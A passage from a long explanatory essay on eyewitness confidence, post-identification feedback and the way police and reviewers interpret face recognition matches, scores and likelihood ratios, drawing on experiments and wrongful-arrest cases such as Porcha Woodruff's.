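A hesitant identification is unreliable whether the lineup was good or bad, because flaws in the procedure don't make a doubtful witness more accurate. Research by Brandon Garrett found that most of the witnesses who misidentified people later cleared by DNA evidence had low confidence at first, though all those he examined were confident by the trial. "Ignoring low confidence in the beginning is a grave error," Wixted said in UC San Diego's *Confidence Counts*.

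*Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, by Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, compares a witness's confidence with the statistic that accompanies a DNA match. A partial profile might match one person in four, while a full profile might match one in 100 trillion. If courts convicted people on one-in-four matches, the courts would be at fault, because the laboratory had told them how weak the evidence was. The comparison is helpful, but a laboratory can calculate its statistic from known genetic frequencies, whereas only studies of other witnesses tested in a similar way can show how often a witness who says "positive" is right.

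The restaurant manager who was "100% percent sure" about Robert Dillon chose him from a lineup that followed a face match, so he would probably have stood out unless the fillers also resembled the man in the footage. We can't assume that the 97 per cent accuracy of confident witnesses in fair lineups applies to her. A match score has the same limitation, because an officer who sees only the number cannot tell how good the photographs were or how many faces the system searched.

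## How does confidence grow after an identification without new evidence?

A witness's high confidence indicates high accuracy only when it is expressed at the first identification. By the trial, a witness who hesitantly identified the wrong person may sound as certain as one who was correct from the start. Wells and Bradfield showed in 1998 that a single remark from the officer who ran the lineup can cause much of this change.

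### "Good, you identified the suspect"

*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) describes the original experiment. Volunteers watched a video of a gunman and then chose someone from a lineup that did not contain him, so every choice was a mistake. The experimenters told one randomly assigned group, "Good, you identified the suspect", told a second that the suspect was a different member of the lineup, and told a third nothing. Everyone then answered questions that witnesses often face at trial, such as how certain they had been when they chose, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid.

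Compared with people who heard nothing, those who heard praise remembered being more certain, and those told they were wrong remembered being less certain. Praise also led people to remember having had a better view and paid closer attention. The remark came after the video and the choice, so it changed only what people remembered about them.

By 2003, researchers had tested more than 1,150 people in this way, and in some conditions praise moved the average answer by more than one standard deviation. In 2014, Steblay, Wells and Douglass pooled 20 published studies with more than 7,000 participants. The National Academies' slide set *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* covers their review and lists the effects of praise on six answers. Each effect size is the difference between the average answers with and without praise, divided by the standard deviation. The last column is based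 on the assumption that the answers follow bell curves.

| Question | Effect size | Share of witnesses without feedback who fall below the average praised witness |
|---|---|---|
| How certain were you? | 0.98 | 84% |
| How willing would you be to testify? | 0.98 | 84% |
| How good a basis did you have for choosing? | 0.90 | 82% |
| How easy was it to choose? | 0.86 | 81% |
| How good was your view? | 0.58 | 72% |
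| How closely were you paying attention? | 0.48 | 68% |

An earlier review, Douglass and Steblay's *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (2006), found that feedback had smaller effects on witnesses' answers to more factual questions, such as how long the culprit was in view. Telling witnesses they were wrong also had less effect than praising them.

For a court, the most important result of the 2014 review may be how many mistaken witnesses become highly confident. Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, reports that 6 per cent of mistaken witnesses expressed confidence of 80 per cent or more without feedback, compared with 29 per cent after praise. A confident statement is therefore much weaker evidence after praise. Its likelihood ratio is the share of accurate witnesses who are that confident divided by the share of mistaken witnesses who are. The ratio is highest if every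 accurate witness is that confident, so it is at most about 17 (1 / 0.06) without feedback and about 3.4 (1 / 0.29) after praise.

Feedback also affects witnesses to real crimes. Wright and Skagerberg (2007), in *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, questioned 134 witnesses at a British identification suite, before and after they learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler. The answers they gave before learning this helped to distinguish those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler, and learning the result changed their answers.

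### Why a remark changes what witnesses remember

Wells and Bradfield suggested that most witnesses never form a clear memory of how certain they were or how well they could see. When asked later, they work out an answer from what they now know. A witness who has heard that she picked the suspect may conclude that she must have had a good view.

If this explanation is right, feedback should do less harm when witnesses think about their certainty before they hear it. In a 1999 experiment, Wells and Bradfield asked some witnesses to spend three minutes thinking privately about their confidence, view and attention before receiving feedback. This largely removed the effect of the feedback. The result supports the rule that police should record a witness's confidence immediately, because witnesses must think about their confidence to state it.

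Time does not seem to protect witnesses from the effect of feedback. Wells and colleagues showed 253 students a one-minute video of a man on a roof dropping an object down an air shaft, and then told them he had planted a bomb. All the students picked someone from six photographs, none of which showed him. Some heard feedback on their choice immediately and others 48 hours later. Praise had much the same effect after two days, although the researchers had expected the delay to protect witnesses by giving them time to reflect. It also made little difference whether students answered the questions straight after the feedback or two days later. Praise on the way home from the police station could therefore do as much harm as praise during the lineup.

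If the person running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is, he can't give this feedback on the spot. In a 2013 survey that Smalarz cites, only 31 per cent of US police agencies ran lineups this way. Even with this procedure, the witness can usually tell that she picked the suspect once prosecutors charge him.

A second lineup with the same suspect can also make a witness more certain, which is why the 2020 review advised police not to repeat lineups. But the risk to innocent people may depend on how they were first seen. In an online experiment, 285 people watched a mock crime, and some of them then saw a lookalike of the culprit on a mock social media site. A week later, those who had seen the lookalike were less likely than the others to pick the real culprit from a lineup. When the lineup contained the lookalike but not the culprit, having seen the lookalike before made no significant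 difference to accuracy. The participants were divided among several conditions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### How people judge a confident witness

Jurors can't see how a witness's confidence developed, and they find witnesses very persuasive. In a 1974 experiment by Loftus, 18 per cent of mock jurors voted to convict on circumstantial evidence alone, and 72 per cent did so when the case also included an eyewitness. When the defence proved that the witness had very poor vision and had not been wearing his glasses, 68 per cent still voted to convict.

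People can tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones to some extent, but praising the witnesses can remove this ability. In 2014 Smalarz and Wells filmed witnesses giving testimony and showed the films to other people. Viewers believed 70 per cent of the accurate witnesses and 36 per cent of the mistaken ones when the witnesses had received no feedback. When the witnesses had been praised, viewers believed about 63 per cent of both groups.

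Smalarz then tested a remedy by filming some witnesses as they answered questions about their view and confidence, before they received feedback. She showed these films to some of the people who judged their testimony. Neither making the recordings nor showing them reduced the effect of feedback on those judgements. This isn't strong evidence that early statements are useless, because feedback in this second experiment did not impair people's ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, so the recordings had no impairment to correct. A court can also treat the early statement as the evidence and disregard the later one, instead of leaving jurors to reconcile the two.

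The reason a witness gives for her confidence can also mislead people. Dodson and Dobolyi found that people trusted a completely confident witness less if she mentioned a visible feature ("I remember his nose") than if she said "I would never forget him" or gave no reason. They judged identifications justified by a visible feature to be nearly 25 per cent less accurate. Psychologists call this the *featural justification effect*. Perhaps people assume that a witness who mentions only a nose remembers little else.

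In a 2024 experiment described in Palo Alto University's *AI and Eyewitness Testimony*, Kelso, Grabman and colleagues tested whether AI advice could correct this bias. They showed 1,010 people a series of lineup identifications, each with a confident statement that mentioned either a feature or simple recognition. Some participants received no help. The rest saw the AI's estimate of how likely the witness was to be right, presented alone, with a graphical explanation, or in a format meant to make them think harder before accepting it.

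The bias disappeared among participants who rated the AI as very useful, but remained strong among those who distrusted it. This doesn't prove that trust made the difference, because the researchers measured people's opinions of the AI rather than assigning them at random. People who were already willing to change their minds may have rated it more highly. The AI's estimates also ranged only from 63 to 86 per cent, and all the identifications were correct, so the experiment could not show whether the advice helps people spot a mistaken witness.

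In a second experiment, in Kelso's *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?* (2024), the AI's advice helped people tell correct identifications from incorrect ones when witnesses cited a feature or said they recognised the person. It did not help when witnesses said only that the person seemed familiar.

### How one of 73 candidates became a named suspect

A match score stays the same after the search, but police can describe the match in stronger terms each time they pass it on. This seems to have happened before Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the events behind her lawsuit against the detective, LaShauntia Oliver.

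Laurence Walker told police that a man had stolen his car at gunpoint after Walker had spent part of the day with a woman he didn't know. The woman appeared to have helped the robber. The next day, a petrol station's camera filmed a woman returning Walker's phone, and Oliver sent stills from the footage for a face search. They were not high-definition, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline.

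On 2 February the search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them to a single lead, Woodruff, though the court found no evidence of how the investigator did so. An analyst reviewed the choice and a manager confirmed it. The next day Walker picked Woodruff from six photographs, and the day after that Oliver wrote a request for an arrest warrant. A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate all approved it.

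Eight people, including Oliver and Walker, had now endorsed the identification, but only Walker's choice had added anything that looked like new evidence of who the woman was. The warrant request also used Woodruff's name when it described what the woman had done, so a reader could easily have thought the woman's identity was settled. Judge Judith Levy found no evidence that Oliver knew these statements were false.

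Police also had a lead that did not depend on Woodruff's face. On the day of the search, they arrested a man driving the stolen car. He looked at a picture of the woman and said she was a Facebook friend of his named Trinidad. Walker gave the same name that day.

Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February. As soon as Oliver saw Woodruff, she realised they had the wrong woman, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the footage was not. But Oliver believed she couldn't disregard a valid warrant, and she failed to reach the prosecutor that day. She told the magistrate about the mistake, but the magistrate said only a prosecutor or judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff had contractions in custody and went to hospital after her release that evening. The charges lasted until 7 March.

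Nobody measured how certain the officers were at each stage, so we can only infer any growth in their certainty from what they wrote and did. The feedback experiments tested witnesses, not police analysts, so they can't show whether a colleague's approval makes an analyst more certain. But other police documents contain similar language. *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) describes an Indiana case in which a detective obtained a warrant by stating that he had used face recognition software "to positively identify the female suspect".

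### Counting the same resemblance twice

Walker's choice was weaker support for the match than it looked. He had spent hours with the woman and said yes when Oliver asked if he was sure, but he had also been drinking and thought she had drugged him. More fundamentally, as with the manager who picked Robert Dillon, the software had already selected Woodruff for her resemblance to the woman in the footage. The lineup used an eight-year-old mugshot instead of the photograph from the search, but using a different picture of Woodruff didn't solve this problem.

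According to Wessler, Detroit police had already arrested two men, including Robert Williams, after the same steps. In each case, they obtained a warrant based only on a false match and a pick from a photo lineup.

Bayes' rule can combine a match and a witness's pick, but the second likelihood ratio has to take account of the first piece of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR(match) × LR(pick, given the match)

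The last term is the ratio of how often witnesses pick guilty suspects to how often they pick innocent ones, when the software has matched both. Using a ratio based on ordinary innocent suspects would be a mistake, because they usually look less like the culprit than those the software has matched.

In the earlier example of a search through a million faces, the matched candidate had a 31 per cent chance of being the right person. If witnesses pick guilty suspects 46 per cent of the time, how much a pick should change that chance depends on how often they pick an innocent lookalike.

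| Witnesses pick an innocent lookalike | Likelihood ratio of the pick | Probability of guilt after match and pick |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of the time, like any innocent suspect | 15.3 | 87% |
| 10% of the time | 4.6 | 67% |
| 20% of the time | 2.3 | 51% |
| 46% of the time, like the culprit | 1 | 31% |

The first row treats the match and the pick as independent, and an officer who multiplies the two ordinary ratios gets 87 per cent. In the last row, the pick adds no evidence because witnesses can't tell the lookalike from the culprit.

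The lineup in Robert Williams's case may have been close to the last row. The security guard who picked him had not seen the theft and based his choice on the footage (WGCU, 2020). The software had compared Williams with the same recording, so the guard's choice gave police a second opinion on the footage and did not test a witness's memory.

Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance can be far more useful. Suppose phone records place 80 per cent of guilty suspects near the scene but only 2 per cent of innocent ones, whatever they look like. Records placing the suspect near the scene would then have a likelihood ratio of 40 and would raise the probability of guilt after the match from 31 to 95 per cent. If the records placed the suspect somewhere else, it would fall to about 8 per cent.

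The ACLU (2024) argued in a court brief that the search had made Walker's identification too unreliable to justify Woodruff's arrest. Levy found the brief's arguments about the limits of face recognition compelling, but did not decide the question because Woodruff's lawyer had declined to adopt the argument. She dismissed the lawsuit in August 2025, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that the lawyer planned to appeal. Levy added that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, because officers had no warning from earlier cases against relying on face recognition in this way.

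No one yet knows how often witnesses pick an innocent person found by a face search. Margaret Bull Kovera, an expert witness for Williams, thought he very probably looked more like the thief than any of the fillers did, because the software had chosen him from millions of photographs and a detective had taken the fillers from a saved collection. Research on ordinary lineups supports her concern. Colloff, Wade and Strange cite several reviews that found witnesses pick a suspect more often when the fillers look less like him.

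The results of one experiment seem to conflict with this. Police Professional's *Counter-intuitive approach to line-ups improves eyewitness reliability* describes a study of 19,732 people in which all the fillers fitted a basic description of the culprit. Using fillers whose faces looked less like the culprit's helped people pick him when he was present, without making them pick an innocent suspect more often when the culprit was absent. But this result may not apply when software has selected an innocent suspect from millions of people because he resembles the culprit.

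No published experiment seems to have put people found by a face search into lineups and counted how often witnesses pick them. The FaceNet study by Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024), *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, comes closest, because the software and the participants judged the same lineups. But the researchers chose the innocent suspects from a modest pool of faces, using people's similarity ratings. A direct test would search a gallery that does not contain the culprit, put the top candidate in a lineup, and compare how often witnesses pick him with how often they pick an innocent suspect who only fits the description. It would also need to vary the gallery's size, since a search of 19 million faces should find a closer lookalike than a search of 10,000.

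## Does seeing the machine's answer change human judgement?

A face or fingerprint search usually ends with a person comparing the images. This check best protects an innocent candidate if the reviewer judges the images independently of the system. But reviewers often see each candidate's rank, score or whether the system declared a match. Experiments show that this information can change how alike two images seem and how readily people accept a match, but it affects their final choice less consistently.

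### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested 23 qualified fingerprint examiners who believed they were doing ordinary casework. Each examiner received 160 fingerprint marks of medium or low quality. Each mark came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates from a database search, and the examiner had to reach a conclusion on every candidate. The researchers put the true match at or near the top of some lists and at or near the bottom of others, and left it out of about half the lists.

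Examiners spent longest on the true match when it was at the top of the list. They failed to identify it about 27 per cent of the time, and overall this rate did not clearly depend on its position. When they compared quickly, however, they were more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top.

False identifications were rare (49 in 55,200 comparisons) and clustered in the first two positions of the list. Dror and Wertheim set aside 37 of them as possible clerical errors, because the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list. The other 12 also clustered near the top.

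The researchers blame the ranking for the errors, but the wrong candidates apparently stayed in the system's order, so those at the top probably looked most like the mark. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of the errors occurred on lists with the true match lower down. That doesn't show that the ranking caused them, because an examiner who overlooked the true match could still have mistaken the closest lookalike for a match.

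A ranking can also help examiners find true matches. In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled some of the lists, and examiners missed more true matches on those, but a third experiment found no such difference. Changing the spread of the scores had weaker effects than changing the order. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) reports that one fingerprint service is considering both hiding the scores and shuffling the list. The experiments suggest that shuffling could lead its examiners to miss some true matches.

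### "Same person" or "different people"

A system that declares a match gives the reviewer a more direct hint than a ranking does. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers and excluded those who misjudged pairs of celebrity photographs, leaving 343. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certain they were different people to certain they were the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people". The researchers told one of these groups that the labels came from a computer and another that they came from a human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

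The labels moved the average rating by 0.39 points. When two photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person 25 per cent of the time if the label read "same person" and 17 per cent if it did not. But "same person" labels also led them to accept more of the true matches, and overall accuracy stayed between 73 and 75 per cent whichever label they saw.

Howard and colleagues found that the labels led volunteers to require less similarity before they accepted a match. They found no clear sign that volunteers became worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, which would be expected if labels drew attention away from the faces, as other researchers had suggested.

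The supposed source of the label made almost no difference. A "same person" label raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points when it was attributed to a computer and by 8.3 points when it was attributed to a human. Yet 18 per cent of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with only 8 per cent of those asked about computers. A colleague's opinion might therefore sway an officer as easily as the software's result.

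Following a label can be rational. By Bayes' rule, a "same person" answer from an accurate system should make a reviewer more willing to accept a match, and the volunteers could not have known that these labels were worthless. The harm comes when somebody later counts the reviewer's agreement as independent evidence.

People seem to rely on labels more when they can see less of the face. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a digital mask over one face in each pair, in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. The table shows how often participants mistook two different people for the same person.

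| Experiment | Label: "different people" | Label: "same person" |
|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues, no masks | 17% | 25% |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 16% | 21% |
| Barragan and colleagues, masks | 13% | 33% |

Masks more than doubled the labels' influence on the ratings. They also reduced accuracy from about 80 per cent to between 63 and 70 per cent, but participants were just as certain of their answers. In a second study, Barragan and colleagues told people how accurate the algorithm was, and concluded that awareness of its possible errors offset the extra influence that masks gave the labels. These experiments did not use CCTV images, but a blurred still also hides much of the face, so it may make reviewers similarly dependent on the machine.

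### Random scores of 98, 90 and 84

A police reviewer often sees several candidates, each with a score. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 American adults a surveillance image of an armed robber and photographs of three men who looked somewhat like him, all presumably innocent. They randomly assigned the men "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each man's similarity to the robber from 1 to 7, then picked one of the men or "none of them".

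| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of the 110 people who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores appeared to change how similar the faces looked to people, but not whom they accused. Reporting only the ratings would wrongly suggest that high scores made people in this study identify the wrong man. Leaving the ratings out would hide a possible harm, because a reviewer who thinks a candidate looks very like the culprit may say so to a colleague or write it in a warrant application, even if the score didn't determine the choice.

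The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on choices. Only 110 people made a choice, so the true share who would pick the top-scoring man could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 43 per cent. Many participants also seem to have paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors when asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. The researchers had planned to exclude the rest, but kept everyone once they saw how many had failed.

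Even the effect on the ratings may be due partly or entirely to the order in which the men appeared, because the man with a score of 98 always came first and the man with 84 always came last.

Seventy-four per cent of participants picked an innocent man, which may be the most worrying result. The scores could have contributed to this, because 84 looks high to anyone who reads it as a percentage, and people who see that every candidate scores at least 84 may assume that one of them must be right. Stewart and Kukucka could not test this because they had no comparison group that saw the same faces without scores.

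The participants were not professional examiners, and each completed only two short tasks, one with scores and one with biographical details. The culprit was never among the candidates, so the experiment can't show whether accurate scores would help people find him. It is reasonable evidence that a score can change how alike two faces seem, but weak evidence of how often scores lead trained reviewers to a false match.

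In the other task, the details did affect choices. The researchers chose one of three men at random to describe as having convictions for similar crimes, and he received 43 of the 84 identifications. However, all the faces in this task were of Black men, all those in the task with scores were of white men, and most participants were white. It is therefore unclear whether a criminal record is more persuasive than a score or whether the participants found these faces harder to compare.

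### Reviewing a list of lookalikes

People find candidate lists difficult even when they see no scores or rankings. For *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used software to search more than a million Australian passport photographs for the faces most like an applicant's. They showed people the applicant's photograph and eight candidates in random order. Half of the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant, often taken many years before.

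In the main comparison, 48 untrained people gave the right answer for 47.6 per cent of the lists. The 24 passport officers who used such software at work did no better, at 48.1 per cent, and officers with more years in the job were no more accurate. Seven specialist facial examiners got 69.1 per cent right. The specialists picked the wrong face less often than the others, but were just as likely to say the applicant was not in the list when he was.

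The software made the reviewers' task harder because it was good at finding similar faces. White and colleagues compare their results with an older experiment in which people looked for a face among ten, in photographs taken minutes apart, and made errors about 30 per cent of the time. Ageing explains part of the higher error rate in the new study, but not why people so often picked someone from lists that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the close lookalikes that a search of a million faces can find.

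Longer lists add to the problem. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, found that lists of 100 images led to more false identifications, fewer correct ones, lower confidence and slower answers than shorter lists, among both novices and experienced reviewers. People who found the right face tended to find it quickly, while those who didn't find it often guessed.

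These experiments used older software. A modern system will usually put the right person first if he is in the gallery and the photographs are good, so reviewers may gain little from looking far down the list. But if he isn't in the gallery, better software will only find closer lookalikes, which makes the reviewer's job even harder.

### Better than people, worse than the machine

A reviewer and a machine could do better together than either does alone if the reviewer accepted the machine's correct answers and corrected its mistakes. Carragher and Hancock tested this in five experiments in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022). Participants judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with a simulated system's answers displayed. Other participants had no help in either half and did not improve.

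The researchers based the system on a real neural network. The network had made no errors on these faces, so they added some, usually on the pairs closest to its threshold.

| Simulated system | System alone | People without help | The same people with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stated | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy stated, similarity value shown for each pair | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
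| Accuracy stated | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Errors only on pairs people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Errors only on pairs people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

In every row, people were more accurate with help but still less accurate than the system. Neither the similarity values nor advance knowledge of the system's accuracy made a clear difference.

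Most of the shortfall came from people overturning correct answers. In the experiment in the table's first row, the system made only two errors in 84 pairs, while the average participant made about 14 with its help. At least about 12 of those 14 errors were therefore on pairs that the system got right. The participants knew that the system was 97.6 per cent accurate, so in this case they relied on it too little.

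They also accepted some of its errors. When the system wrongly labelled two different people as the same, accuracy on those pairs was on average 15 percentage points lower than without help. Its wrong answers reduced accuracy even when it failed only on easy pairs, which at least 89 per cent of people had judged correctly unaided. Carragher and Hancock had expected people to correct the system in these cases.

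But the participants did not follow the machine blindly. A system that was right only 54.8 per cent of the time barely changed their accuracy, even when the researchers had told them it would be correct on "most" pairs. People could apparently tell when a system was poor overall, but they had little idea which of a good system's answers were wrong.

### Should the machine decide alone?

Anyone who had copied every answer from the 97.6 per cent system would have scored 14 percentage points higher than the average assisted participant, and some people might conclude from this that the human should be removed. Telling reviewers to trust the system more would help them keep its correct answers, but they would presumably also accept more of its mistakes, and a reviewer who accepts every answer catches none of them.

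This argument is strong for comparing two clear photographs but much weaker for a police search. Carragher and Hancock tested members of the public on good, front-facing images, with a system whose accuracy they had set. Nobody knows a system's accuracy that precisely on a dark still from a doorbell camera. A search without a threshold also returns candidates even when the culprit is not in the gallery, and a reviewer then has to reject them all.

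The experiments also tested only one arrangement, in which people see the machine's answer before judging the faces. In the alternative, which researchers call *fusion*, the person judges the faces without seeing the machine's answer, and somebody else combines the two judgements statistically. Carragher and Hancock cite earlier work by Phillips and colleagues in which fusion was more accurate than either humans or algorithms alone.

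Combining a person's answer with a machine's takes more than a yes or no from each. Suppose a machine is right 92.9 per cent of the time and a person 76.6 per cent, and their errors are independent. Only the machine will be right in about 21.7 per cent of cases (0.929 × 0.234), and only the person in about 5.4 per cent (0.071 × 0.766). When they disagree, the machine is therefore right about four times in five, so the best rule is always to side with it. The person's answer can improve the result only if it comes with a measure of certainty, so that a very confident person can outweigh a machine that barely reached its threshold.

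Signal detection theory gives the best result that such a combination could achieve. It measures discrimination by *d′* (pronounced "dee-prime"), the distance between the average matching pair and the average mismatched pair in standard deviations. If the two judges' errors are independent and each reports the strength of the evidence,

combined d′ = √(machine d′² + person d′²)

The 92.9 per cent system whose accuracy participants knew had a d′ of 2.93, and participants without help had a d′ of 1.70. The formula gives a combined d′ of √(2.93² + 1.70²), or about 3.39, which corresponds to about 95.5 per cent accuracy and would cut the machine's errors by more than a third. Participants who saw the machine's answers reached a d′ of only 2.28.

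Real gains would be smaller, because some of the same faces are difficult for both people and machines. Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of 0.56 between people's accuracy on matching pairs and the real network's similarity scores for those pairs. The relationship was weaker for mismatched pairs (−0.27), so people may be more useful for catching false matches than for finding missed matches.

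Fusion also requires a record of how accurate each reviewer is. Individual passport staff in the test by White and colleagues scored from 20 to 85 per cent, so weighting them equally would give the best reviewers too little influence and the worst too much. In a database search, the reviewer's judgement also can't be fully independent of the machine's, because the machine selects which faces the reviewer sees.

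### What a person may know that the machine does not

The decision to arrest someone depends on more than a comparison of faces. Howard and colleagues point out that people can notice suspicious behaviour, use other information to rule out a match and recognise when automatic matching is unsuitable. The detective in Porcha Woodruff's case realised her mistake when she saw that Woodruff was pregnant, which a comparison of faces could not have shown.

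But people don't always use such facts. In Stewart and Kukucka's task with biographical details, one of the three candidates was said to have been in prison during the robbery. This should have ruled him out, yet 22 of the 84 people who picked someone picked him, slightly more than the 19 who picked a man described only as a military veteran. The researchers suspect that some participants noticed the prison sentence but not its dates, and took it as a sign of guilt.

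The reviewer who compares the faces does not need to know about a prison sentence and may judge them more fairly without knowing. The investigator who decides whether to make an arrest must know about it to check the dates.

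## Which way of stating confidence helps people rely on it correctly?

An investigator deciding on an arrest may receive the machine's result as a word, a score, a percentage or a ratio. Suppose a hotel camera films an attacker, and police know only that he was one of 101 guests. They compare the footage with one guest's passport photograph and get a score of 0.48, just above the threshold of 0.47. In the invented calibration table used earlier, that score has a likelihood ratio of 200. If every guest was equally likely to be the attacker before the comparison, the odds that it was this man were 1 to 100. After it, they are 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent.

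Police could report this result correctly in five ways.

| Report | What the officer can infer | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| "Match" | The score passed the threshold | The system has identified the attacker |
| "Score 0.48" | Very little, unless he knows the scale and threshold | There is a 48 per cent chance that it is him |
| "67 per cent probability" | About two in three such matches are true, if the base rate fits the case | The face evidence alone is worth 67 per cent, so other evidence such as the guest list should raise it further |
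| "Moderately strong support" | The likelihood ratio is between 100 and 1,000, if he knows the scale | The guest is probably the attacker, whatever the other evidence |
| "200 times more probable if the pictures show the same person" | How far to move the odds he held before | The odds are 200 to 1 that it is him, or 99.5 per cent |

Only the percentage is a direct answer to the officer's question, but it depends on the number of guests. If police learn that 50 of the others were out that evening, the odds before the comparison become 1 to 50 and the probability rises to 80 per cent. An officer who has the likelihood ratio can work this out, but one who has only the 67 per cent needs the report to give the base rate as well.

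The verbal category comes from a scale that *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) adapts from a European guideline. The category loses a lot of detail. In the hotel case, ratios of 110 and 900 would mean probabilities of 52 and 90 per cent, but the officer would read the same words for both.

### A score or a decision?

Mueller and colleagues compared the first two kinds of report, using a face recognition system that made no mistakes on the test. Participants living in London judged 160 pairs of men's faces, chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs showed different people. Participants rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw the system's answer and rated the pair again. The answer was a similarity score for the 54 people in one experiment, and only "match" or "mismatch"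 for the 56 people in another.

The researchers told both groups that about 10 per cent of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests. They also stretched the system's scale so that its threshold, originally 0.3, appeared as 0.5. They thought the stretched scale would be easier to understand, but did not test this.

Both displays made people better at telling matches from mismatches, by almost the same amount. Nobody reached 100 per cent accuracy, although anyone could have by copying the system.

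People who saw only the system's decisions required less similarity to accept a match than people who saw scores, so they made more errors on the mismatched pairs. This bias was clear within the first 40 pairs. It also affected the ratings they gave before seeing the system's answer for a pair, presumably because they had grown used to reading "match" nine times out of ten. People who saw scores developed a smaller bias, and more slowly.

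The scores also helped people decide how much to trust each answer. People who saw them changed their ratings most when the score was far from the threshold and least when it was close. The correlation between a pair's score and the change in its rating was 0.68 for matching pairs and 0.63 for mismatched ones. For people who saw only the decisions, the correlation was close to zero (−0.11 and 0.06), so they became just as confident about borderline pairs as about clear ones. Mueller and colleagues call this overconfidence and recommend that users always see the score.

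That seems sensible, but the system in the experiment made no errors, so moving towards its answer was always right, even on borderline pairs. People evidently can read a score near the threshold as a sign of doubt, but we don't know whether this would help them catch a real system's errors.

It is also unclear whether the bare decisions created a bias or the scores reduced one. In a third experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs without a machine's help. They were about as willing to accept a match as the people who saw decisions, and more willing than those who saw scores. The scores may therefore have weakened the ordinary low-prevalence effect. This comparison is rough, because the third group did a different task first and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the three experiments.

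Seeing similarity values did not clearly help Carragher and Hancock's participants, but they could answer only "same" or "different", which may have hidden any change in their confidence.

A score from a poor system may not help at all. In *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024), 32 students judged 40 difficult pairs of faces, some of them with scores from a face-matching system. The system would rate a random matching pair as more alike than a random mismatched pair only 74 per cent of the time. Students who saw the scores seemed slightly worse at telling matches from mismatches, but the analysis appears to have counted each student twice, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment with 36 people, scores did not help them adjust their trust when the system's label was wrong.

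### When "weak" evidence counts against the prosecution

Forensic experts often use verbal categories because many people find likelihood ratios difficult. But *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) found that expressing the strength of evidence in words can reverse its effect. In two experiments, students and online participants acted as jurors and received expert evidence with its strength given either as a number or in equivalent words. A likelihood ratio of 4.5 corresponded to "weak or limited" support, 450 to "moderately strong" and 495,000 to "very strong".

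According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, published by the US science writers' association (NASW), jurors who saw a likelihood ratio of 4.5 thought the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty than before, while those who read "weak or limited" thought him less likely to be guilty. This drop is called the *weak evidence effect*. The error can be large, because a ratio of 4.5 should raise a 50 per cent probability of guilt to 82 per cent. Perhaps jurors expect the prosecution to present its best evidence, and conclude from a weak item that the rest of the case is poor.

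Morrison and colleagues report that a later experiment by Martire's team found the same effect when the strength of the evidence was shown by a cross just to the right of a line's midpoint, rather than by the word "weak". In a police search, an officer who reads "weak support" might similarly drop a suspect even though the match slightly incriminates them.

Strong words can overstate the evidence. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, studied answers from 57 facial examiners who each compared the same 20 pairs of photographs. In 12 of the pairs, both photographs showed the same person. The researchers used the spread of answers to place each pair on a scale of support, then calculated how much more common that level of support was among matching pairs than among mismatched ones.

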